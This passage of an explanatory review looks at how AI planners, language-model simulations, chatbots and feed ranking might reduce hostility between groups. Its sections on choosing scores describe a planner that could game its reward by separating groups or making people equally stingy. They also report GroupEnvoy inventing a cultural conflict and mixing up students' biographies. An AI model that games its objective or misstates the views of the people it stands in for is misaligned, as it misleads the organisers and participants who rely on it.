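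The simple rule earned players about as much as the planner did, with less inequality. Koster and colleagues then retrained the planner on data from 453 more groups. The new version earned players slightly more than the rule did, but again less equally. Players preferred the rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand, and they were more willing to play with it again. However, the comparison favored the rule, because players with the rule read a description of how it shared out flowers before playing, while those with the planner were told only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Some of the preference may have been for the explanation. That would be useful to know, because a town could explain a simple rule to its residents more easily than a neural network.

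In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row, and those with the planner earned more in the third than in the first. Groups with proportional shares earned less. These results suggest that people did not learn to exploit the planner as they got to know it better.

### Larger networks, on paper and in simulation

Groups of four or sixteen players are far smaller than a town. Two studies from 2026 consider larger networks, but neither involved human participants, so they can suggest designs to test without showing how people would react.

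Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, simulated networks of 50 individuals, each with a small pool that it shared with its neighbours. A planner decided how to divide each pool. The individuals followed a fixed rule: each picked a neighbour at random and was more likely to copy it the more that neighbour's gains exceeded its own. Individuals who ran too low on resources could not cooperate.

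Equal division led to almost no cooperation. Proportional division kept it at about 50 per cent, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. In networks where a few individuals have many links and most have few, the trained planner raised cooperation to nearly 100 per cent with a Gini of about 0.3. That is close to the least inequality one could expect in such networks. Well-connected individuals draw from more pools, so the Gini would be about 0.28 even if everyone cooperated and every pool were split evenly.

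Two findings from Oin and colleagues are reasons not to trust a learned planner alone. The planner failed to learn a good strategy in all eight attempts without hand-written rules to imitate early in training, but succeeded in seven of eight with them. One of those rules was adapted from Koster and colleagues. The trained planner also did worse on new networks over longer periods, and in two of the four network types, cooperation rose and then declined. A simpler rule that the researchers extracted from the planner's behaviour kept working in all four. It lets individuals with few links keep more of their own pools, mostly rewards contributions among those with a moderate number of links, and shares the pools of the best-connected individuals more evenly. Like the readable rules in the two DeepMind experiments, it matched or beat the planner it was based on by most measures.

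The other study asks how many artificial agents a network should contain. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, derived formulas for networks in which ordinary members copy neighbours who earn more, while agents in random positions behave in a fixed way. One type of agent rewards cooperators and gives defectors nothing. Let c be the cost of cooperating, b the benefit to the other person and k the number of neighbours. Cooperation is then favoured over defection in the long run once the agents' share of the network exceeds this minimum:

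((c/b) × k − 1) / (k − 1)

With the payoffs from the DeepMind game, c/b is 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. If everyone has four neighbours, the minimum share is (2 − 1)/3, or a third of the network. Neutral agents, which give nothing, also help by reducing contact between cooperators and defectors, but they must make up at least two-thirds of the network.

Fu and colleagues found that cooperation peaks at an intermediate share of agents. In their simulated example, with 800 positions and a lower cost of cooperating, the peak lay between 40 and 50 per cent. Defectors exploit the cooperators when there are too few agents, but when there are too many, the ordinary members are so scattered among them that cooperation cannot spread from one person to the next.

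These shares are much larger than any Shirado and Christakis used. At the start of their games, one of a person's roughly 5.4 neighbours was a bot, or about 18 per cent. The formula would require nearly 40 per cent, which fits the failure of the tit-for-tat bots. This may be a coincidence, since links never change in the model and people may not copy their neighbours in the way it assumes. But a single bot that suggested changes to people's links did raise cooperation in groups of 16. If that holds more widely, a designer can raise cooperation much more by suggesting a few changes to who meets whom than by adding many cooperative bots.

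### Strangers without a past

In all three human experiments, the players were strangers who met online for a single session, typically of about half an hour or less, and had no reason to see one another as members of rival groups. In Shirado and Christakis's games, for example, players knew each other by randomly generated names. The researchers note that they did not test whether people respond to other traits of their partners.

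The planners' training has the same gap. In the DeepMind network game, a simulated player's willingness to accept a link depends only on whether the other person cooperated last time, not on religion, caste or party. A planner trained this way cannot learn that a Hindu player might refuse a Muslim who has cooperated in every round, or accept a Hindu who never has.

The outcome was also cooperation rather than hostility, and the experimenters measured it as a choice about small sums of money. A player can pay 0.05 for each neighbour while disliking all of them, or defect against people he has nothing against because defecting earns him more.

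## From cooperation games to groups that dislike each other

A planner that has raised cooperation among anonymous strangers has not yet been tested on groups divided by religion or caste. It could still help people who run contact programmes, because they now choose designs mostly by judgement, and designs seem to differ a lot in how well they work. Software could compare many combinations of team size, group mix, task and duration. The benefit would depend on how much the designs really differ and how accurately we can measure the differences.

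### Picking the best of twenty

The following calculation is an illustration with round numbers, not a forecast. Suppose the true effects of possible designs follow a bell curve with a mean μ of 0.08σ and a spread ω of 0.10σ, roughly what Lowe estimated for clean contact. An organiser tests N designs in separate trials, each with a standard error s of 0.10σ, and keeps the one with the best result. The expected true effect of that design is:

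μ + m × ω² / √(ω² + s²)

m is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.87 for 20 draws. The design that looks best out of 20 has an expected true effect of 0.08 + 1.87 × 0.01/√0.02 ≈ 0.21σ. On a question that divides people evenly, that is about ten percentage points, compared with four for an effect of 0.08σ.

The winner's measured effect will average 0.08 + 1.87 × √0.02 ≈ 0.34σ, which overstates its true effect because half of the variation in the results is luck and the winner has usually had good luck. Choosing the winner also reduces the risk of harm. Under these assumptions, about one design in five makes relations worse, but fewer than one winner in a hundred does.

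The weak point in this estimate is the spread of effects. Lowe's experiments took place in many countries, so some of the variation comes from the place and the people, which a designer cannot change. If only half of the variance comes from the design, and the organiser tests all 20 designs in one town and picks the one that scores best, its expected effect is 0.08 + 1.87 × 0.005/√0.015 ≈ 0.16σ, and the chosen design would do harm about one time in twenty.

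Estimating a design's effect with a standard error of 0.10σ takes 200 people with the programme and 200 without, so testing 20 designs takes 8,000 people. Sharing one control group would cut that to 4,200, while assigning whole teams or villages together would raise it. Testing 100 designs with 40,000 people would raise the first estimate only from 0.21σ to 0.26σ. DeepMind's network planner practised on millions of rounds, far more than any town could supply, so a planner for hostile groups would have to learn mainly from past records or simulated people.

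### The Air Force Academy's squadrons

Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013), in *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?*, used past records to design real social groups. The US Air Force Academy puts its first-year students into squadrons of about 30, who live in neighbouring rooms, eat together and have little chance to mix with anyone else. For years it had assigned them largely at random, so the researchers could see how students' grades depended on their squadron-mates.

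In the classes that graduated from 2005 to 2010, the weakest third of students by predicted grades earned higher grades when their squadron had more students with high verbal scores on the SAT, an American college admission test. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of high scorers was associated with grades about 0.05 points higher, compared with an average of 2.8. The Academy's leaders wanted to help these students because about one student in five was on academic probation.

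Of the 2,705 students who entered in 2007 and 2008, half went into squadrons filled in the usual way. For the other half, the researchers used an optimisation program to give even the worst-placed weak student as many high-scoring peers as possible, while keeping squadrons equal in size and spreading women, athletes and ethnic minorities evenly. The program produced some squadrons that combined weak students with high scorers, and others with mostly middling students. The past data implied that the weakest third would gain 0.053 grade points and nobody would lose.

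Instead, the weakest third did 0.061 points worse than the control group. The middle third, whom the researchers had expected to be unaffected, gained 0.082, and the strongest third did not change. The weakest third's loss is only borderline significantly different from zero, but it is clearly different from the predicted gain. When the researchers simulated the experiment 1,000 times assuming the old pattern still held, the effect on weak students was negative in only 39 runs.

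Carrell and colleagues then asked the students whom they had studied and spent free time with. Among weak students' study partners, the share who were also weak was 17 percentage points higher in the designed squadrons than in the control group. About 12 of those points arose because there were more weak students around, and the rest because students preferred partners like themselves. The share of high verbal scorers among their friends rose by less than one point, compared with the 11 points expected if they had picked friends at random.

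Only about a quarter of students answered the survey, and they were recalling their first year a year or two later. The researchers also could not rule out that the weak students did worse because their squadrons lacked middling students, who may have connected weak and strong students in a normal squadron. Records of second-term roommate choices fit the first explanation, since weak students in the designed squadrons chose strong roommates less often than the mix of available people would predict.

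The obvious checks would not have caught the problem. The share of high scorers in the designed squadrons stayed within the range of past years, and weak students in the few earlier squadrons that resembled the new ones had done slightly better than average. The old relationship between peers and grades still held in the control group and failed only in the squadrons that the program had used it to design.

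These cadets had no quarrel with each other. People from hostile groups have stronger reasons to drift apart, and a squadron with two large blocs and few people in between resembles the evenly split Indonesian communities that integrated poorly. One remedy is to design the group's task as well as its membership. Workers at the Indian bakery's conveyor belt had to depend on whoever stood next to them, whereas a cadet could choose whom to study with. The Academy's program sorted each class only once, but a planner could also watch who spends time together and adjust the groups, as the network planner did each round.

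### Which score to raise

The Academy's leaders at least had a clear measure of success, since grades are easy to collect. Hostility has no such measure, and a planner will raise whatever number its designers choose, whether or not hostility falls.

Surveys are the cheapest option, but participants may give the answers they think the researchers want, a bias called an experimenter demand effect. When Lowe compared outcomes within the same experiments, clean contact had effects almost 0.1σ smaller on paid choices and observed behaviour than on survey answers. Demand effects are one possible explanation, though earlier reviews had found the opposite pattern, in which behaviour changed and attitudes did not. A planner that tried thousands of variations and kept those with the warmest survey answers might simply select the ones that made the organisers' hopes most obvious.

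In games played for real money, a polite answer costs the player something, but the designer must still choose what to measure. A planner rewarded for narrowing the gap between what people give their own group and what they give the other could get a perfect score by making them equally stingy towards both, which would leave the other group worse off than before.

Friendships between the groups lasted longest in the contact trials and are harder to fake. However, a planner could raise their number by introducing only people already willing to make friends. Violence matters most, but it is too rare to guide the search for a good design. If one resident in 1,000 suffers an attack each year, and a good design halves that, a trial of that design alone needs about 47,000 people with the programme and as many without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

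The scores can also conflict, as attitudes and attendance at a cultural event did in Lowe's account of the mixed classes in Lebanon. A planner would have opened more of those classes if rewarded for survey answers, but closed them if rewarded for attendance.

The most worrying shortcut is to keep the groups apart. Suppose people cooperate 80 per cent of the time with their own group and 40 per cent with the other, and half of all links cross between the groups. Average cooperation is 60 per cent. A planner can raise it to 80 per cent by replacing every link between the groups with one inside a group, without anyone treating the other group better. A planner rewarded for reducing fights has the same incentive to separate people, because those who never meet cannot fight. Sherif's staff, for example, could have ended the food fights between the Rattlers and the Eagles by serving them separately.

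Designers can block this shortcut by requiring a minimum number of links between the groups and scoring only what happens across them. They can also measure everyone who started, including those who dropped out, so that a planner gains nothing by driving away the most hostile people. It also helps to report several scores separately, as Oin and colleagues did with cooperation and inequality. A single average can hide opposing effects. The Academy's designed squadrons had an average effect of 0.001 grade points across all students, but one third of students gained and another third lost.

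### Practising on simulated people

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might supply more realistic simulated people than those in the cooperation games, since a researcher can describe a person to the model, including their party and religion, and ask it to answer as that person would. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) simulated American Democrats and Republicans playing games with money. In an earlier experiment, real Democrats gave 0.66 more to a member of their own party than to a member of the other, and real Republicans gave 0.65 more. One model produced gaps of 0.72 and 0.73 when given long invented life stories, but 1.66 and 0.26 when given only a short list of traits such as age and income.

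So simulated people can start out with about the right amount of favouritism, at least with a suitable model and prompt. A planner also needs to know how that favouritism changes when people meet under different designs.

Evidence on predicting such changes is encouraging when it covers many studies. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated strongly with the 469 real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, but they systematically overestimated the size of the effects. The correlation was weaker in 15 megastudies, which are closer to a designer's problem because they compare many treatments.

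Newer models also forecast results well directly from a study's plan. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested them on economics trials whose results came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts missed by 0.053σ at the median and 0.098σ on average, compared with 0.082σ and 0.122σ for guessing the average effect of the other trials. After allowing for chance error in the trials, the model's average squared error was less than half that of the guess.

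If a forecast could likewise explain half of the variation among 20 contact designs, picking the design with the highest forecast would yield 0.21σ, as much as the trial with 8,000 people would, without recruiting anyone. But the economics trials tested very different programmes, which are probably easier to tell apart than 20 versions of one programme. An average forecasting error of 0.098σ is also about as large as the whole spread of contact effects.

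Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, got much worse results when they simulated individual participants in two trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor had raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models trained on related trials and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Training on a pilot sample from the trial itself produced more plausible estimates, but the models had mostly reproduced the pilot's chance results. The pilot showed an effect of 1.6 points, and the models trained on it alone predicted 1.6 to 2.8. Across all the treatments, their errors were not detectably smaller than those of a forecast of no effect. The models were older than the best ones in Vivalt's test, so newer ones might do better.

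The study closest to the problem of hostile groups is *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026), in which a language model replaced emotive words in opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American outlet. The change had no effect on human Republican readers, but it had robust effects on simulated readers from all six models tested. In a second experiment, the model reframed the issue itself, and real conservatives trusted the headlines more. The simulated readers mostly shifted in the same direction, though sometimes too far. Three of the models wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly. All six wrongly predicted that the strongest partisans would respond most, so a planner trained on these simulated readers would have targeted the wrong people.

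Simulated groups have done somewhat better. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulated small groups discussing foreign-policy decisions. The effects pointed in the same direction as in human groups in five of six comparisons. Random guessing would match at least five about one time in nine, so this is modest evidence. The researchers recommend using such simulations to decide which treatments to test on people.

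Making simulated answers more lifelike may not make the estimated effects more accurate. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments and brought their answers closer to human ones. But in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) found that the realism of answers was only weakly related to the accuracy of effects. They simulated 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate attitudes. The simulated answers were almost as close to the real ones as those from simple statistical models, but the estimated effects were about twice as far off as the statistical models' estimates. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers usually made the estimated effects less accurate.

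The errors were largest for behaviour. Belief in climate change correlated with taking action at only 0.11 among real participants, but at 0.39 to 0.75 among simulated ones, depending on the prompt. If the actions of simulated Hindus and Muslims match their stated attitudes as closely, a planner will learn that improving what people say about the other group also improves how they treat it. The contact trials often contradict this.

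Optimisation makes such errors worse because it favours designs that score well, including those that do so because the simulation is wrong about them. The earlier formula gives the size of this problem if s now stands for the simulator's error. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the simulator misjudges each design by 0.20σ, and the planner picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 designs, for which m is about 3.24. The winner will appear to have an effect of 0.80σ, but its true effect will average about 0.22σ. Simulating more people doesn't help, because the simulator repeats the same mistake with each of them.

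An effect of 0.22σ would still be an excellent result, but the calculation assumes that the simulator's errors are no larger for unusual designs. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) found that models predicting behaviour from descriptions of tasks can pass the standard checks but fail badly in new conditions, sometimes reversing the true relationship. The Academy's much simpler statistical model failed in a similar way.

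Language models may also be too optimistic when they suggest or judge designs. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 26 models proposed hypotheses for problems taken from recent papers. Their hypotheses predicted the absence of an expected effect even less often than those in the papers did. When models rated ideas, they placed nearly all of them in the upper middle of the scale. Many contact programmes have effects close to zero, so a model that rarely predicts no effect would approve too many of them.

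Simulation therefore seems more useful for shortlisting designs than for choosing the best one. An organiser could use it to cut 1,000 designs to 20, test those on people, and then run a fresh trial of the best one. If that design's true effect is 0.21σ, about 700 people would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes methods for combining model predictions with human data and for dividing a budget between them. The gain may be small. In the Swedish trial, using predictions was equivalent to adding at most about 250 participants to the existing 1,657, and an ordinary regression on four survey questions did nearly as well.

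More accurate simulations of people would need better records of how real people behave. McKee and colleagues built their simulated people by watching people play the same game the planner would manage. Doing the same for hostile groups would take records of rivals meeting for weeks under many different designs, and most contact experiments have been too short and compared too few designs to provide them.

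## Contact that software arranges, moderates or simulates

Several teams have used software to connect members of hostile groups or to simulate contact between them. Unlike DeepMind's network planner, none of these programs learned its design by trial and error. The simplest pair people up and give them a task, while others steer a discussion or take the place of the other group.

### A quiz that needs both parties

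Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist (not the Greene of the Mexican experiment), wanted a form of contact that people would enjoy and that could reach many of them. His team built Tango, an online quiz that pairs a Democrat with a Republican as teammates. The partners are anonymous and coordinate their answers by text chat, against a timer.

According to the Harvard Gazette's *Social media fueled divisions. Teaming up may help heal*, the researchers field-tested questions until they had a set that one party reliably answers better than the other. Democrats are more likely to know the main characters of the Netflix series "Stranger Things", and Republicans the family from "Duck Dynasty". Suppose, with invented numbers, that players know the answers to 80 per cent of the questions that favour their own party and 30 per cent of those that favour the other, and that a team scores if either partner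 knows the answer. Two Democrats miss a Democratic question with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and a Republican one with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so they score 73.5 per cent on a balanced quiz. A mixed team misses either kind with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and scores 86 per cent. The mixed team's lead is half the square of the knowledge gap, here 0.5²/2 = 0.125, so there would be no lead if both parties knew the answers equally well.

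Other questions are uncomfortable for one side. Democrats are more likely to know that immigrants commit relatively few crimes, and Republicans are more likely to know that few gun deaths involve assault-style weapons. A player who would get one of these questions wrong must take a political opponent's word for an awkward fact or lose the point. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can a Game Help Heal Division?* (2026), an account by one of the project's funders, explains that these questions come only after easier ones have built some rapport.

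*Defusing political animosity in the United States* (Woodley, DeFilippis and colleagues, 2025) tested the game in five randomised experiments, four of them preregistered, with 4,493 people. After an hour with a partner from the other party, players felt warmer towards that party, divided money more evenly between the parties, and thought better of how the other side saw them. These effects lasted for up to four months. Attitudes to democracy also improved, and those effects lasted a week.

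*Building a Bigger Us* (Greene, 2024), a set of prepublication slides, reports a gain of 9 points on a 0–100 warmth scale in one experiment with 626 people. That is 0.44σ, using the standard deviation of 20.5 points that Voelkel and colleagues found on a similar scale. The same players decided how to split $100 between the parties, and the researchers carried out the decision of a randomly chosen player, so generosity had a small chance of costing real money.

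If Tango's 9-point effect had faded as fast as that of the average treatment for partisan animosity, about 2 points would have remained after one week and half a point after two, and the effect would have been undetectable at four months. Tango is an exception because its effect lasted that long, although it may have been far smaller than 9 points by then.

An hour of any enjoyable game might put people in a generous mood, so the comparison group matters. Greene's team at Cornell University compared mixed pairs with pairs who had similar politics. In the mixed pairs, 73 per cent of players chose to share their contact details with their partner, against 60 per cent in the similar pairs. If the 188 students who completed the study split evenly between the two kinds of pair, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 18. The result is worth following up because ties between particular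 people lasted longest in the face-to-face trials.

Greene suggests that the game works when players enjoy it, feel successful, sense mutual respect and see their partner as typical of the other party. The last of these is Hewstone and Brown's condition for a change to spread to the whole group. Tango also gives partners roughly equal standing, because each is the expert on about half of the questions. In the Mexican experiment, only contact between equals had an effect three weeks later. Nobody has yet varied these features within the game to see which one makes the effect last. The game's creators ran the trials and hope to spread the game, and the players were Americans who had agreed to take part in a study.

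Tango doesn't depend on AI. People wrote and tested the questions, and the software only has to record each player's party, match players and run the clock. A planner could search for the questions with the widest knowledge gaps, but a quiz of only those questions might persuade players that the other party is as foreign as they had thought. The harder practical problem is that both partners must be online at once, so the team runs events for students and employees. WBUR (2026) reports that Harvard students played the game at their 2025 freshman orientation.

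### Why online contact looks stronger

Tango's large effect fits a wider pattern. In Lowe's collection of preregistered trials, the seven online experiments had effects about 0.25σ larger than the 34 in-person ones, and controlling for the length of contact and the timing of the survey did not remove the gap. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If single results typically differ from the average by 0.15σ, as they do among the trials of clean contact, the standard error of the gap is about 0.15 × √(1/7 + 1/34) = 0.06σ, a quarter of its size.

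Lowe offers three explanations. People may be less anxious typing to a stranger than sitting next to one. Researchers may run online experiments more carefully, with participants who pay closer attention to the contact and the survey. Or participants may be more likely to give the answers they think the researcher wants, because an online experiment feels less like ordinary life than a football league does. The first two would be encouraging for designers, though attentive paid participants are a poor guide to how distracted members of the public would behave. The third would mean that some of the apparent advantage is not real.

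The type of conflict is also a confound. Six of the seven online experiments concerned American-style party conflict and had people meet supporters of a rival party, and partisans may be easier to reconcile than members of different castes or religions. In one of these, Rossiter and Carlson had some participants chat about the 2020 election with an opponent and others write an essay on it alone. Three days later, animosity was 0.36σ lower among those who had chatted. The seventh experiment, Majumdar's WhatsApp chats between Hindus and Muslims, also had strong effects, so party conflict cannot be the full explanation, but one experiment is limited evidence. Lowe suggests randomising whether people meet online or in person, which would settle much of this.

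Seeing the other group online is not enough by itself to reduce prejudice. *Can intergroup contact on social media improve intergroup relations?* (2025) describes a field test that changed the racial mix of the accounts posting to participants' real Twitter feeds. Across three studies with 646 participants, people with more contact on social media were less prejudiced, both at any one time and over time, but changing the mix had no detectable effect on attitudes or behaviour. Friehs and colleagues found much the same pattern in the panel surveys. Scrolling past a post requires no reply or cooperation, unlike Tango, where players cannot do well without their partner.

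### Programs that run the discussion

Moderating a conversation involves more decisions than choosing who takes part. In 2022, researchers in Afghanistan used a program to do part of a moderator's job. *GroupEnvoy* (Hata, Chujo and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as evidence that an AI facilitator can reduce anxiety and prejudice between ethnic groups. The researchers formed 32 online groups of four, each with two Pashtuns, who have long dominated Afghan politics, and two Tajiks or Hazaras. The groups spent two hours drafting a proposal on Afghanistan's frozen assets, then three days on a plan for informal settlements.

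In 24 of the groups, the program sorted each comment into an issue, an idea, or an argument for or against. It posted about one short prompt for every three comments, for example asking about the merits of an idea. The researchers chose the members, topics and rules. The program selected only which comments to follow up, and it could not recognise a prejudiced remark.

Participants reported how close a relationship they would accept with someone from the other group, on a scale from marriage to exclusion from the country, and how nervous they would feel as the only member of their own group in a discussion. Prejudice and anxiety fell in the groups with the program, but neither fell significantly in the eight groups without it. The groups with the program also produced more ideas.

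This result is early and fragile. The two sets of participants differed by about 0.3σ on both measures before the conversations began, which makes the later changes hard to interpret. The researchers did not preregister the analysis, which treated people who had spent days talking to each other as independent. All 128 participants were graduates who spoke English. Nobody surveyed them again after the last day or observed how they later treated the other group. Nobody tested a human moderator either, so the benefit may come from moderation of any kind.

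Newer programs based on language models can also contribute content. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested a bot that follows a chatroom, identifies arguments nobody has made and adds them. In two preregistered experiments it widened the range of arguments, and telling people that it was an AI made no significant difference. A wider range of arguments does not necessarily reduce hostility, however, and that would need a separate test.

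Hata and colleagues used a language model to bring one group's views into another group's discussion. They recorded three Chinese students in Japan discussing how to prevent conflicts in a shared dormitory and gave the model the transcripts. Groups of Japanese students then worked on the same problem. Some could question the program, GroupEnvoy, which answered on the Chinese students' behalf, while others read a document with the same material.

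Two of the Chinese students later checked the program's 30 replies. One recognised or agreed with 29 of them and the other with 28. The errors were worrying, though. One reply mixed up two students' biographies, another introduced a cultural conflict that nobody had mentioned, and a third overstated a point that one reviewer disagreed with.

Only 17 Japanese students took part, nine using GroupEnvoy and eight reading the document. A trial that small can reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 standard deviations or more. The abstract reports greater improvement with GroupEnvoy, but the trial found no significant difference between the two conditions on any of its eight measures. One of these was anxiety, which fell on a seven-point scale from 5.30 to 4.13 among GroupEnvoy users and from 4.40 to 4.06 among readers. The GroupEnvoy users improved more mainly because they had started out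 more anxious, and the two groups finished almost level. The researchers took their measurements straight after the session, so they could not tell how long any change lasted.

In the interviews, three of the nine students with GroupEnvoy had left it to the program to think about the Chinese side and concentrated on reaching a consensus, which is a risk for designers to consider. Most of the nine said they were now less reluctant to meet Chinese students, but no keener to seek them out. Several readers of the plain transcripts, however, said they now wanted to meet the students.

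### Chatbots that play the other side

In the most extreme version, people interact with a simulated member of the other group instead of a real one. Some of this work is still at the idea stage. Hermann and colleagues have proposed AI agents designed to contradict stereotypes. *AI-driven digital humans for E-contact*, by Manfredi, Puzella and colleagues, is a protocol, reviewed before any data collection, for a study in which 70 white university students in Italy would talk daily for three days with a Black or a white digital avatar. It contains no results.

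*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* reports results from five preregistered studies with 3,960 Americans. The first measured how much people dislike the idea of talking to someone from the other party. Participants chose repeatedly between three minutes of conversation about immigration and a varying number of minutes spent thinking about their own death, and had to go through with their last choice. They found the conversation as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death when the opponent was human, but only 5.06 minutes when it was a bot. This supports Lowe's first explanation, since replacing the person with a bot removed much of the dread.

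In another of the studies, Democrats talked for ten minutes with a bot playing a Republican, argued with a bot about cats and dogs, or played the arcade game Space Invaders. Those who talked with the Republican bot rated real Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 in each of the other two groups. The five-minute chat whose effect mostly faded within a week initially raised warmth by 9.75 points, slightly more than Tango's 9.

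The bots seem to work mainly by correcting beliefs. Democrats had badly underestimated how much Republicans care about buying green products. The bot that played a Republican understated it too, but by less, so Democrats who moved towards the bot's position became more accurate. The bot that played a Democrat overstated how much Democrats care, and was further from the truth than Republicans' initial guesses. Republicans still became more accurate, but much less so than Democrats did. When a language model rated the transcripts, the political bots differed from the cats-and-dogs bot more in how far they contradicted stereotypes than in how friendly they were.

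If the information is what reduces hostility, the chatbot may not be essential. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared arguing about politics with an AI partner to a similar task without one. Overall, the AI partner did not reduce partisan feeling more. It had a possible advantage of 0.33σ when people argued for their own views, just short of statistical significance, and almost none when they argued against them. The students who read GroupEnvoy's source material also improved on most measures. Chatbots look much more effective when compared with a conversation about pets than with reading the same material.

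*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* varied a bot's party and its opinions separately. Each of 1,983 Americans wrote down a view on a political issue, then discussed it with a bot from their own or the other party that either agreed or disagreed. Compared with agreeing bots from people's own party, agreeing bots from the other party narrowed the gap in people's warmth toward the two parties by about 5 points, mostly by making them like the other party more. Disagreeing bots from their own party narrowed the gap by 3 points, but mostly by making people like their own party less. A planner that measured only the gap would count both results as progress.

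The researchers argue that participants could hardly have been answering to please them, since everyone did the same task and would have had to guess which version the researchers favoured. But these effects had faded by the follow-up, at least four weeks later, and the researchers accept that this fits either a real but brief change or answers that reflected only the immediate situation.

### What a simulated opponent leaves out

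An obvious objection to simulated contact is that talking to a bot is not meeting the other group. One of Hata's participants said her overall impression had hardly changed, and gave as a reason that she had been talking to an AI and not the actual person. A bot can't become a lasting friend, and it can express only what its training and instructions contain. The bot opponent that warmed people most agreed with them because the researchers had told it to, and participants found such bots less representative of real partisans. A designer who tuned a bot for warmth would produce an opponent that agrees far more often than real ones do, and people might then be disappointed when they met a real one.

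Defenders reply that simulated contact can be a rehearsal for real contact. In the synthetic contact studies, 67 per cent of participants who had a five-minute chat about immigration then chose a real conversation with an opponent over reflecting on death, compared with 61 per cent of those who chatted about pets. Participants had to do what they had chosen. But if a real conversation reduces animosity by 0.36σ, as Rossiter and Carlson's did, the six-point gain would reduce it by only about 0.06 × 0.36 = 0.02σ on average across everyone who talked to the bot. Nobody has tested whether repeating the chats would add to this.

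A rehearsal also changes only one side. When a Democrat talks to an imitation Republican, no Republican learns anything about Democrats. The three Chinese students whose words went into GroupEnvoy never took part in the Japanese students' discussions, and Hata and colleagues did not measure whether the Chinese students' view of the Japanese had changed.

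## Changing how feeds show the other side

Few people will ever chat with a simulated Republican, but many read about real ones every day on social media. A program chooses and orders the posts they see, which is called feed ranking. Feed ranking changes the information people have about each other, and a platform can alter the ranking for every user at once without persuading anyone to join a league or play a quiz.

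### How a ranking system scores posts

When someone opens X (formerly Twitter) or Facebook, the ranking system gathers candidate posts, some of them from accounts the person follows. It estimates how likely the person is to like, repost or reply to each one, multiplies each probability by a weight, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(repost) + w₃ × P(reply)

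Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, note that X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. In an example with invented probabilities, a reader has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.2 per cent chance of replying. Ignoring reposts, the photo scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.15. A post that insults the reader's party has a 1 per cent chance of a like and a 2 per cent chance of an angry reply, so it scores 0.01 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.55 and appears above the photo.

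Platforms usually aim for engagement, such as likes, replies and viewing time, because they want people to come back and these actions are easy to record. They also assume that people engage with what they value. Epstein and colleagues tested that assumption on 715 American users of X. The accounts people followed mostly expressed values they shared (average correlation 0.30), but the posts the algorithm promoted tended to express values they did not (−0.15). The posts people liked and reposted matched their values well. The posts they replied to matched much less, and those Democrats replied to went slightly against their values. This may be because people reply to posts that annoy them, but the researchers have not yet tested that in an experiment.

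Facebook had a similar problem when its "Bringing People Closer Together" update began to favour reactions and comments. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) found that posts about the political outgroup drew especially many comments and angry reactions. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's engagement algorithm chose with those the same users would have seen in chronological order. They found that the algorithm's choices expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility to the other side and left readers feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about it.

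One remedy is to limit how much a few extreme users influence the ranking. Northwestern University (2026) describes a test of such a "diversified extremity" feed on Bluesky, where it reduced toxic political content without making people's experience worse. William Brady, who led the study, said in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* that his team was only making feeds more representative, not making claims about "what is good or bad".

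### Approval from both sides

Bridging ranking goes further and rewards posts that people on both sides approve of. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition to design better feeds, tested one version. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, describe how a language model rated posts from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat would find them, and did the same for an average Republican. A post needed at least 3 from both, and the lower of its two ratings decided how strongly the system favoured it. Here is how three invented posts would fare:

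| Post | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack on Republican senators | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 (excluded) |
| A report on interest rates | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A veteran's story about a local hospital | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Averaging the two ratings would rank the attack above the report, because one side's enthusiasm would make up for the other's dislike. Using the lower rating prevents this. The weak point is the ratings, which came from a model guessing at the views of two imaginary people. The team did not systematically check them against the views of real people.

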